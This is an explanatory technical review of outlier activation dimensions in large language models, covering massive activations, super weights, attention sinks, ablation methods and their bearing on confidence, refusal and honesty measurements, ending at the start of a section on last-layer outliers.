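# What outlier activation dimensions do for model confidence, refusals and honesty

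## Three kinds of outlier, and how to test what they cause

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, one list for each word or fragment of a word, and revises those lists layer by layer before it predicts what comes next. Most of the numbers are small, but a few, at fixed positions in the list, are tens or even thousands of times larger than the others. Engineers noticed these outlier dimensions while compressing models to save memory, and soon learned that deleting a handful could ruin a model with billions of parameters.

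Because these few numbers have such a large effect, they are an obvious place to look for the source of behavior people care about: a model's confidence in its answers, which requests it refuses, and whether its statements match what it internally represents as true. This is hard to test for two reasons. Researchers use the word "outlier" for at least three different things, and a result about one may not apply to another. Also, the easiest experiment, deleting a part and seeing what stops working, often damages a model in ways that have little to do with what the part normally does.

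### From text to a probability

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Every later layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, and each entry in it is a coordinate (researchers also write "dimension", "feature" or "channel"). In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) write the rule as Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ + Fᵢ(Hᵢ), where Hᵢ is the residual stream entering layer i and Fᵢ is what that layer computes from it. Because layers only add, a large value that enters early stays until a later layer adds a similar value of the opposite sign.

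Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It compares the current token with itself and every earlier token, converts the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's vector. Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first, that receive much of this weight but carry little information. The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original length.

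In most current models a normalization step rescales the residual stream before either block uses it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides every coordinate by the vector's root mean square:

RMSNorm(x)ⱼ = gⱼ · xⱼ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of coordinates and gⱼ is a weight the model learns for coordinate j. Llama models use RMSNorm, while GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, as Kaul, Ma and colleagues note in *From Attention to Activation* (2024). LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean first.

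Because RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the vector's root mean square, one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates that all equal 1, its root mean square is 1, and RMSNorm leaves it unchanged apart from the learned weights. If one coordinate is raised to 1,000, the root mean square rises to about 15.7, and the division shrinks each of the other 4,095 coordinates to about 0.064.

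After the last layer and a final normalization, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row in the matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that row with the final vector. Each coordinate therefore makes a separate contribution to each logit. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) used this in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* to add up what a chosen group of coordinates contributes to a prediction. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Halving all three logits gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the ranking stays the same but the model is much less confident in its top answer.

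### How compression exposed the outliers

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. A simple 8-bit scheme, called absmax, multiplies every value by 127 divided by the largest absolute value, then rounds to a whole number between −127 and 127. If the values are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.1, the multiplier is about 115, and all three are recovered with an error below 0.005. Adding a fourth value of 100 lowers the multiplier to 1.27. The 100 is still recovered exactly, but 0.3 rounds to 0, while 0.8 and 1.1 both round to 1 and come back as 0.79.

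*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) recounts that researchers had already linked outlier dimensions in BERT, an earlier and smaller language model, to how often tokens occur in training data. Outliers became a more pressing problem as models grew. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) compressed models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts real text (lower is better). With absmax, the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 12.45 to 19.08, while the compressed model half its size scored 14.59. The cause was a small set of very large values. A 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 of them in a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates. Keeping those coordinates in 16-bit precision restored the original perplexity.

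Newer models still have extreme activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured 24 recent checkpoints from eight families in the main comparison of *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, and peak values ranged from roughly 100 to about 700,000. Parameter count predicted the peak poorly, and higher peaks were associated with larger 8-bit quantization error.

### Three definitions

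Dettmers and colleagues empirically chose the thresholds for deciding which coordinates to protect, so these are practical cutoffs and don't mark a natural boundary. They chose a magnitude of 6 because compression stopped hurting perplexity once they protected every coordinate that reached it. They set the other two thresholds, 25% of layers and 6% of token positions, so that their smallest model would have exactly one outlier feature.

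In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described values that are rarer and far larger than outlier features. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. Such values occurred in only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first period or line break. The researchers' definition, which they call loose, applies to a single value at a single token, whereas an outlier feature is a whole coordinate tracked across many tokens.

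Macocco and colleagues fed 50,000 text fragments to each of eight models, ranked the magnitudes of all last-layer activations, and called the top 1% extreme. They defined a last-layer outlier dimension as a coordinate whose median activation falls in that range, so it is extreme for at least half of all inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these dimensions out of several thousand, and most were not outliers in earlier layers.

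| Kind | What it is | Criterion | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier feature (Dettmers and colleagues) | A coordinate | Magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions | Inputs to attention and feed-forward weights, many tokens |
| Massive activation (Sun and colleagues) | A single value | Magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median | Residual stream, mostly middle layers, very few tokens |
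| Last-layer outlier dimension (Macocco and colleagues) | A coordinate | Median activation within the top 1% of magnitudes in the layer | Final vector, most inputs |

The thresholds can give odd results in borderline cases. Chen and colleagues found that 20 of their 24 checkpoints contain massive activations by the 2024 criterion. One of the four exceptions, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has a peak of 7,968 but fails because the median magnitude at that token is 13.9, so the peak is only about 574 times the median. The other three, all from the Qwen3.5 family, fail because their activations are smaller overall.

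Other papers classify outliers differently. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, also count three kinds, but theirs are outliers in activations, weights and attention scores, each defined as more than 1,000 times a mean. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats outliers in layer outputs and massive activations as the same thing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces massive activations back to the coordinates that Dettmers and colleagues found, and treats the two as one phenomenon. When a paper uses the word "outlier" alone, readers have to check how many tokens are involved and at which layer.

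### Whether the kinds coincide

Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations are simply extreme outlier features. They applied the Dettmers thresholds to two models and also required each coordinate to pass on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates carried massive activations.

Work on compression has mostly kept the distinction. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) separates massive activations, shown before normalization, from "channel-wise" outliers, shown after it. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025), which studies models that generate text by diffusion, separates "normal" outliers, which appear at all tokens, from "massive" ones, which appear at a few.

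In some models, however, one coordinate can be broadly large and also carry a massive activation. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also large at most other tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates stand out at every position, with the most extreme values at the first. Neither team applied the Dettmers thresholds, so these cases do not contradict the 2024 count under its own criteria.

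A model can also have one kind of outlier without another. In Qwen3-Next the highest value in the residual stream is only 38.5, too small for any massive activation, yet coordinate 1572 is larger than all the others across tokens. Qiu and colleagues also report persistent outliers without massive activations in GPT-OSS, but Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b and list it among the models that meet the criterion for massive activations. Macocco and colleagues applied An and colleagues' criterion to the final layer and found no massive activations there. The safest reading is that the three definitions pick out different patterns, which share coordinates in some models and not in others, so a finding about one kind needs a new test before anyone extends it to another.

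### Confidence, refusal and honesty as measured quantities

Two common measures of confidence are token probability, the softmax probability a model assigns to its answer, and stated confidence, what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%". The two can differ, and an intervention may change one without changing the other.

Calibration compares either measure with how often the model is right. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

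ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10. The ECE doesn't show whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so a claim about overconfidence also needs evidence that confidence is higher. A low ECE also doesn't imply skill, since a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

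The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, usually measured on harmful requests. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it declines, often measured on questions with alarming words in them, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. A common shortcut is to search the response for phrases like "I can't help with that" and count everything else as compliance. This can mislead experiments on outliers, because if a model is reduced to producing gibberish, its responses count as compliance.

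Truthfulness means saying what is true, and researchers measure it by scoring answers against known facts. Honesty means saying what the model itself represents as true, so a model that repeats a common misconception it has learned is honest but not truthful. Honesty is harder to measure because it requires an independent estimate of what the model represents. Researchers may use the answer the model gives without pressure to answer differently, or train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a statement is true. A higher truthfulness score alone doesn't show whether an intervention improved the model's recall, made it more willing to report what it represents, or merely made it more cautious.

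### What each test can show

The weakest test is correlation, in which a researcher records an activation over many prompts and checks whether it rises and falls with the behavior. A strong correlation means the activation carries information about the behavior, which may be enough for a monitoring tool. It does not show that the activation causes the behavior, since a third factor can drive both. For example, rare words could change an outlier's size and also make the next word harder to predict. Macocco and colleagues found that many last-layer outlier dimensions correlate with how common the predicted token is. They called this suggestive but not enough to uncover the mechanism, and then calculated how much those dimensions contribute to the logits of particular tokens.

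Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. Zero ablation sets the component to zero, but zero may not be a neutral value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary to a model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about this particular input. Spoofing is damage from the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may clash with the remaining components and produce internal states that never arose in training.

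Li and Janson also estimated how much spoofing matters. Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes all of its information about the input, so if zero does more harm than the best possible constant, the excess must come from spoofing. They searched for the best constant for each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2-small, on the task of identifying which of two named people received an object. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing the output with its average. Most of the damage measured by zero ablation therefore came from inserting a bad value.

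Zero is an especially abnormal value for a massive activation. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is about 18 standard deviations from the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, it is about 87 standard deviations away. Zeroing a massive activation also changes the other coordinates through normalization. In the example of 4,096 coordinates above, setting the value of 1,000 to zero makes every other coordinate about sixteen times larger after RMSNorm. Later layers then receive input on a scale that never normally occurs at that position, and anything that depends on those layers can fail, including refusals, correct answers and grammar. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes the same problem with ordinary components, where zeroing one that is irrelevant to a task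 can disrupt later ones that the task needs. So when a behavior disappears under zero ablation, the removed part may have produced it, or may only have kept the inputs to the components that produce it within their normal range.

Mean ablation replaces the component with its average over many inputs, which avoids most of that shock. When Sun and colleagues set massive activations to zero, the two LLaMA2 models collapsed, but setting the activations to their averages changed almost nothing. A harmless mean ablation shows that the variation between inputs has little effect, but it doesn't show whether the model needs the constant value itself. This distinction matters for refusals and honesty because a value that is nearly identical for every prompt cannot by itself determine which requests a model declines, though it could still support the computation that does.

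Removing an equal number of random coordinates tests whether the chosen ones are special. Dettmers and colleagues removed at most seven outlier features and saw perplexity rise by 600 to 1,000%, against 0.1% for seven random coordinates, so the harm depends on which coordinates are removed. But this control does not match the size of the disturbance. Zeroing a typical activation moves the vector by 0.2, while zeroing the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B moves it by more than 2,500. A fairer control moves the vector as far as removing the outliers does, but in a random direction.

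Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, used such a control to test the average direction of the residual stream, a mix of many coordinates, in the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2. At layer 10, removing each vector's component along this direction shifted the next-token probabilities by 0.52 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Subtracting the same amount along a random direction shifted them by 0.022. Removing half of the component along the average direction shifted them by 0.040. Strong firing among feed-forward units rose with each step of removal and fell slightly when the component was doubled. Finally, Tuomi moved the removed amount onto a random direction, which kept the vector's length about the same. The units still fired almost as much as after plain removal, so the change in length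 and its effects through normalization do not explain the result.

In the opposite test, the experimenter adds a direction v by replacing an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, v might be the difference between average activations on refused and answered requests. If refusals increase, pushing along v is sufficient to cause them, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses v to refuse. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions, including ones built from mean differences, move activations outside the model's natural range. Even swapping a coordinate between two natural activations can do this. If natural activations fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives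 (r, r), which lies outside the circle.

Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, activate pathways that are normally inactive, yet still produce exactly the behavior the experimenter predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that such cases are hard to catch because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, cites a related warning from earlier work on editing facts that the layer where an intervention locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit.

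A causal claim about an outlier dimension is therefore strongest when several results agree. The behavior should change more as the intervention gets larger, and more than it does under a random disturbance of equal size, while fluency and accuracy on unrelated tasks stay steady. If the whole model gets worse along with the behavior, the experiment shows that the model depends on the dimension, but little about the dimension's specific effect on confidence, refusal or honesty.

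## How massive activations form and what they do

In LLaMA2-7B, the first token of a prompt starts with an ordinary vector. After the second of 32 layers, two of the vector's 4,096 coordinates have values of about 2,557 and −1,507. Both stay close to those values until layer 30, then fall. Many other models show the same pattern with different numbers. The path of these values through the network explains why zeroing them can ruin a model and why they carry so little information about any particular prompt.

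### The block that writes the values

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces massive activations to the fourth of 64 blocks in LLaMA2-7B and the fourteenth of 72 in Qwen3-8B, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Both are feed-forward blocks.

These blocks use three weight matrices. The gate and up matrices each turn the normalized vector h into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron. The block applies a smooth nonlinear function, SiLU, to the gate list and multiplies the two lists entry by entry (written ⊙). The down-projection matrix then maps the products back to the length of the residual stream:

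FF(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

For a token that is about to develop a massive activation, SiLU returns its inputs almost unchanged. The block then multiplies one linear function of h by another, so its output grows with the square of the input. In the affected coordinates a single direction s dominates the result, and coordinate k receives approximately

FF(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here λₖ depends only on the weights, and it is far larger for a few coordinates than for the rest. A token that aligns with s ten times as strongly as another gets a value a hundred times as large. The coordinates with large λₖ share almost the same s, so they spike together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another.

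The first token aligns with s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to the first token in every prompt, and that map turns the token's vector toward s. The token's identity hardly matters. In a test from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 31,887 of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items developed massive activations in first position. Periods and line breaks align with s for a similar reason. Several heads in the early layers put most of their weight on the delimiter itself, so it behaves much as if no tokens came before it.

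Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same sudden jump across model families and named its location the massive emergence layer. In Qwen3-4B, their main case, the learned RMSNorm weights before this layer's feed-forward block enlarge the first token's vector much more than the others, and the feed-forward block then amplifies the difference. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates the massive activation while normalization regulates its size.

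Massive activations usually form in a single layer, but there are exceptions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* lists two blocks where they form in Qwen2.5-7B. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found several separate jumps in activation size in the middle layers of Falcon-2-11B.

### Super weights

Very few weights in the down-projection matrix produce most of a massive activation. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one such weight, which they called a super weight, in an early layer of Llama-7B. It connects neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968. At the first token, both the neuron's output and the weight are unusually large, so their product dominates everything else the block adds to that coordinate. Most models they examined had no more than three super weights, and Phi-3-mini had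 six. The super weight they list for LLaMA2-7B writes to coordinate 2533, and the one for LLaMA2-13B to coordinate 4743. Sun and colleagues had found massive activations at both coordinates.

Yu and colleagues set the super weight in Llama-7B to zero to test whether it causes the massive activation. The activation shrank by 75%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing 7,000 other large weights instead, some larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%.

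The researchers then removed the weight but restored the original massive activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of the loss. That figure may be too high, because the restored scores on two of the seven tasks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. On a third task, LAMBADA, accuracy reached only 12.8%, compared with 73.5% originally. Without HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the recovery is about 31%. By either estimate, more than half of the damage came from something other than the loss of the massive activation. One likely reason is that the super weight acts at every token position, so removing it changes ordinary vectors too.

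Removing the super weight also shifted probability toward function words and punctuation. Across 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, the period's rose about fivefold and the comma's about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress such words, but other kinds of severe damage might produce the same shift, because a model that can no longer use its context can still predict common tokens from their overall frequency. The drop in the top prediction's probability is also not evidence that the super weight normally makes the model overconfident, because accuracy collapsed along with confidence.

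Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) replicated the collapse in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them, including from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. That model's accuracy on a four-choice science test fell less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, since ranking four fixed answers is easier than writing text. In five other models, the researchers removed weights chosen only by size, which had no measurable effect. A large weight matters only if it is positioned to create an activation spike. Training only the super weights reduced accuracy to chance. Qin (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, reports a similar concentration at the level of neurons, where masking 3 to 10 of them, almost all in down-projections, destroyed language ability.

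### From a huge value to an attention sink

After the early block writes a massive activation, the residual stream carries it forward. Later blocks add to the same coordinates, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Those blocks receive the vector only after normalization. In LLaMA2-7B, the values 2,557 and −1,507 give the first token's vector a root mean square of about 46. Dividing by 46 leaves about 55 and −32 in the two spiking coordinates and about 0.004 in a typical one, before multiplication by the learned weights. This removes almost everything specific to the token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* confirms this by comparing different tokens that carry massive activations. Their vectors point in various directions before the spike and in almost exactly the same direction after it.

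This constant vector then attracts attention. A head scores each earlier token by comparing its key vector with the current token's query vector, and the score depends on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key is shorter than other keys but aligns much more closely with the queries of later tokens. The alignment outweighs the short length, and the first token becomes an attention sink. In 99% of the model's heads, the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average, which is the paper's threshold for counting a head as having a sink.

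Two observations connect these sinks to massive activations in existing models. Shi and colleagues found that sinks begin in the layer right after the emergence layer. Gu and colleagues fed models a prompt of one token repeated many times, and the sink disappeared in the LLaMA and Mistral models they tested. In those models, every position then has the same vector, including the massive activation, so attention spreads over all of them.

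Late blocks cancel the massive activations by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign into the same coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, most of this happens in block 62 of 64, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, while An and colleagues describe a more gradual cancellation over the last few layers. Either way, the massive activations are mostly gone before the model computes its logits, which fits Macocco and colleagues' finding that the final layer contains none.

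### Zero against the mean

Sun and colleagues compared zeroing massive activations with replacing them by their averages, changing the values only once, in the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing at most four numbers made perplexity overflow to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing an equal number of typical activations did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 text sequences left perplexity at its original 5.47 in the 7B model and 4.88 in the 13B model, and changed accuracy by no more than 0.02 percentage points. Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations are fixed but indispensable biases, meaning constants that the network adds whatever the input.

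Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models. Replacing massive activations with their averages was again harmless. Zeroing them ruined some models and barely affected others, as a selection of their perplexity scores on WikiText shows:

| Model | Unmodified | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
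| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The 2024 conclusion that the values are nearly fixed holds for all these models, but only some of the models need them. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which. Models whose massive activations rise sharply, plateau and then fall sharply tend to lose the most performance when the activations are zeroed, but Gemma-7B is an exception. Size doesn't predict the effect within the Gemma-2 family either, where zeroing multiplies the smaller model's perplexity by more than twelve and raises the larger one's by 11%.

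The re-examination also found that Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models have massive activations only when the input begins with the special start-of-text token. Sun and colleagues left that token out by default, so a researcher who copied their setup would find no massive activations to ablate in these models. Massive activations usually appear at the first token and delimiters, but in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models they also appear at content words such as "polished" and "cold".

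### How they grow during training

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked massive activations over the course of training, using their own 51-million-parameter model and saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. Chance largely determines which coordinates become massive. In three runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, the three largest coordinates at the sink token did not overlap. The choice settles early within a single run, with the eventual top three holding the first three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000. A finding about coordinate 2533 in one model therefore gives no reason to look at coordinate 2533 in another.

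The size of massive activations depends on weight decay, a standard training rule that pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. When McClendon and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, the typical activation at the sink token kept growing without weight decay but shrank by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. Across runs with different decay strengths, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would about halve the peak.

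McClendon and colleagues also tested an explanation of why training favors large values. Later tokens attend heavily to the sink, so during training the error signals from all those tokens flow back into one position. Normalization divides these signals by the vector's root mean square, so a large vector damps them. If this is right, the signal's size multiplied by the root mean square should stay constant when researchers remove individual large coordinates. The product stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so in this small model the damping came from many large coordinates together. The result may not carry over to fully trained Pythia models, where a few coordinates exceed the rest by much more.

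### Massive activations and sinks can exist separately

In existing models, massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tests whether one requires the other by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changing one design choice at a time. The standard model had a peak activation of 3,818, sinks in 46.0% of its attention heads and a perplexity of 10.1.

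One variant replaced normalization with a bounded function that acts on each coordinate separately. Its peak activation was only 153, yet 61.0% of its heads had sinks, and perplexity was 10.0. Another variant kept the standard design but computed the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024 tokens. Its peak activation rose to 38,470, while the share of heads with sinks fell to 13.0% and perplexity stayed at 10.1. Sinks can therefore form without massive activations, and most sinks can disappear while massive activations grow tenfold, without worsening average prediction quality.

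These results also limit what we can conclude from the ablation experiments. A trained model may collapse without its massive activations because its later layers adapted to them during training, but a model that never develops them can perform equally well. So the collapse is evidence that the trained network depends on these activations, but it doesn't show that language modeling requires them.

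### Rival accounts of what they do

Two results besides mean replacement directly support the fixed-bias account. Sun and colleagues split each attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from sink tokens and the part from all other tokens. The sink part was nearly identical at every position, as a constant would be. They then trained a GPT-2 model in which each attention head had its own extra learned key and value, and massive activations did not form. But Owen and colleagues found that the same change did not prevent them in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, where the peak activation was 1,512 with the extra vectors and 1,416 without them. In GPT-2, where the change did prevent them, scores on a commonsense test were lower throughout training.

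On another account, sinks let a head switch itself off. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. If p is the weight on the sink, v the sink's value vector and m the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, the head's output is

output = p · v + (1 − p) · m

Gu and colleagues and An and colleagues both found that v, the value vector of the outlier token, is small compared with the value vectors of other tokens. The head's output is then close to (1 − p) · m, where p is the share of attention on the outlier token and m is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. An and colleagues observed that p ranges from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens, so a head passes on between about 5% and 80% of m. They call this context-aware scaling and prefer it to a fixed bias as an explanation.

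Experiments with explicit gates favor the switching account for sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that when each head had its own gate, computed from the current token's vector, only 6.4% of heads had sinks and the peak activation fell to 186. A gate with a fixed learned setting left sinks in 41.3% of heads and a peak of 1,884. This difference would be hard to explain if heads needed only a constant. In a second test, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid scores that don't have to add up to 1, and no sinks emerged in models of up to one billion parameters. A head in such a model can give every token a low weight, so it doesn't need a sink.

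The two accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the same mechanism. The sink's vector is fixed, but how much attention it receives varies with the attending token. Even Sun and colleagues' extra key and value work this way, since each query determines how much weight the extra key gets.

A third explanation is that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information between tokens, and after many layers their vectors could become too similar to be useful. Attention to an uninformative first token would slow this blending. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, and McClendon and colleagues both credit the idea to Barbero and colleagues (2025), and McClendon and colleagues add that it concerns long contexts in particular. In the experiment above, training on late positions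 alone removed most sinks, and when the loss covered only positions 2,048 to 4,096, 1.2% of heads still had them. Such training should have preserved sinks if protection in long contexts were the main reason for them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* concludes that sinks mainly help some heads focus on nearby words. Less blending may still be a side effect, since a head that attends only to nearby words mixes in less information from distant ones.

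Fahradyan and colleagues propose a fourth account, in which massive activations make a network robust to small, deliberately harmful changes in its input. Their argument starts from a network whose neurons switch on or off at a boundary. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, the distance from the input vector x to that boundary is

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If one coordinate of x is huge and the neuron gives it enough weight, x lies far from the boundary, and a small change can't flip the neuron. With fewer neurons near a switching point, the network responds more simply to small changes.

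Fahradyan and colleagues tested this in Pythia 160M by zeroing the six largest activations and attacking the model with tiny changes to its token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They measured the model's accuracy without the attack and its consistency, which is the share of predictions, correct or not, that the attack left unchanged.

| Pythia 160M | Accuracy | Consistency under attack |
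|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| Six largest activations zeroed | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| Six random activations zeroed | 40.6% | 6.1% |

Consistency, which measures robustness, fell by 85%, while accuracy fell by 49%. The number of neuron boundaries near each input rose by about a third, as the account predicts. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four activations cut consistency from 59.4% to 2.0%.

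These results don't show that massive activations exist to provide robustness. Zeroing them damages the model generally, and a damaged model may flip its predictions easily because no token has a clear lead, as in the super weight experiment, where "the" had a probability of 9.0%. The random control removes the same number of activations but disturbs the vector far less. The proof also leaves out attention and normalization. In a transformer, normalization caps every coordinate at the square root of the number of coordinates (64 for a vector with 4,096) before the learned weights apply, so a value of 100,000 moves the input to a neuron hardly further from its boundary than a value of 10,000 does. And in Pythia the large values occur at every token, which makes them closer to outlier features than to massive activations in the strict sense. A cleaner test would be to zero the massive activations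 in OPT-6.7B, where doing so doesn't change perplexity, and check whether consistency still falls.

The switching account has the best experimental support as an explanation of sinks. Massive activations seem to be one common way that models with standard normalization form sinks, and the damping of error signals may help explain why these activations grow so large. Robustness may be a further consequence, but the evidence so far doesn't distinguish a specific effect on robustness from general damage to the model.

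### What a constant value cannot do

An activation that has the same value for every prompt carries no information about whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. The massive activation at the first token is constant in this way if every prompt begins with the same start-of-text token. No token attends to later ones, so nothing later in the prompt can change the first token's vector in any layer. The massive activation there is the same for a request about making poison as for one about baking bread, so any information that distinguishes the two requests must be elsewhere.

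Massive activations at later delimiters can vary with the prompt, since those tokens come after part of it. The evidence that they act as constants comes from experiments in which replacing them with their averages did not harm perplexity or accuracy. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Owen and colleagues measured refusals, calibration or truthfulness after the replacement. Perplexity averages over many ordinary tokens and could miss a change in a rare behavior. Repeating the replacement on matched harmful and harmless requests would show whether it affects refusals.

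Comparisons between base and chat models also indicate that the massive-activation mechanism is largely in place before a model learns what to refuse. Developers teach models to refuse mostly after pretraining, in the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates before and after that stage. Gu and colleagues found attention sinks in 99.0% of heads in the base version of LLaMA3-8B and 98.9% in the chat version, although in Mistral-7B the share fell from 97.5% to 88.3%.

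Refusals and truthful answers could still depend on massive activations indirectly. The weight p that a later token gives to the sink depends on that token's query, and therefore on the prompt. A head could pass on information about a harmful request when there is one and output almost nothing otherwise, using the same constant sink in both cases. Removing the sink would disrupt the head's control over its output, even though the sink contains no information about harm. Some researchers also look for signs of hallucination in attention to sinks because this weight varies.

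But large values are not always constant. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Fahradyan and colleagues found that the largest activations appear in different positions for different digits, so in that network they carry information about the input. The argument from constancy therefore applies to massive activations at the first token and, with less certainty, at delimiters. It doesn't apply to outlier features, which are large at many tokens, or to last-layer outlier dimensions, many of which vary with how common the predicted token is.

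## Last-layer outlier dimensions and the pull toward common words

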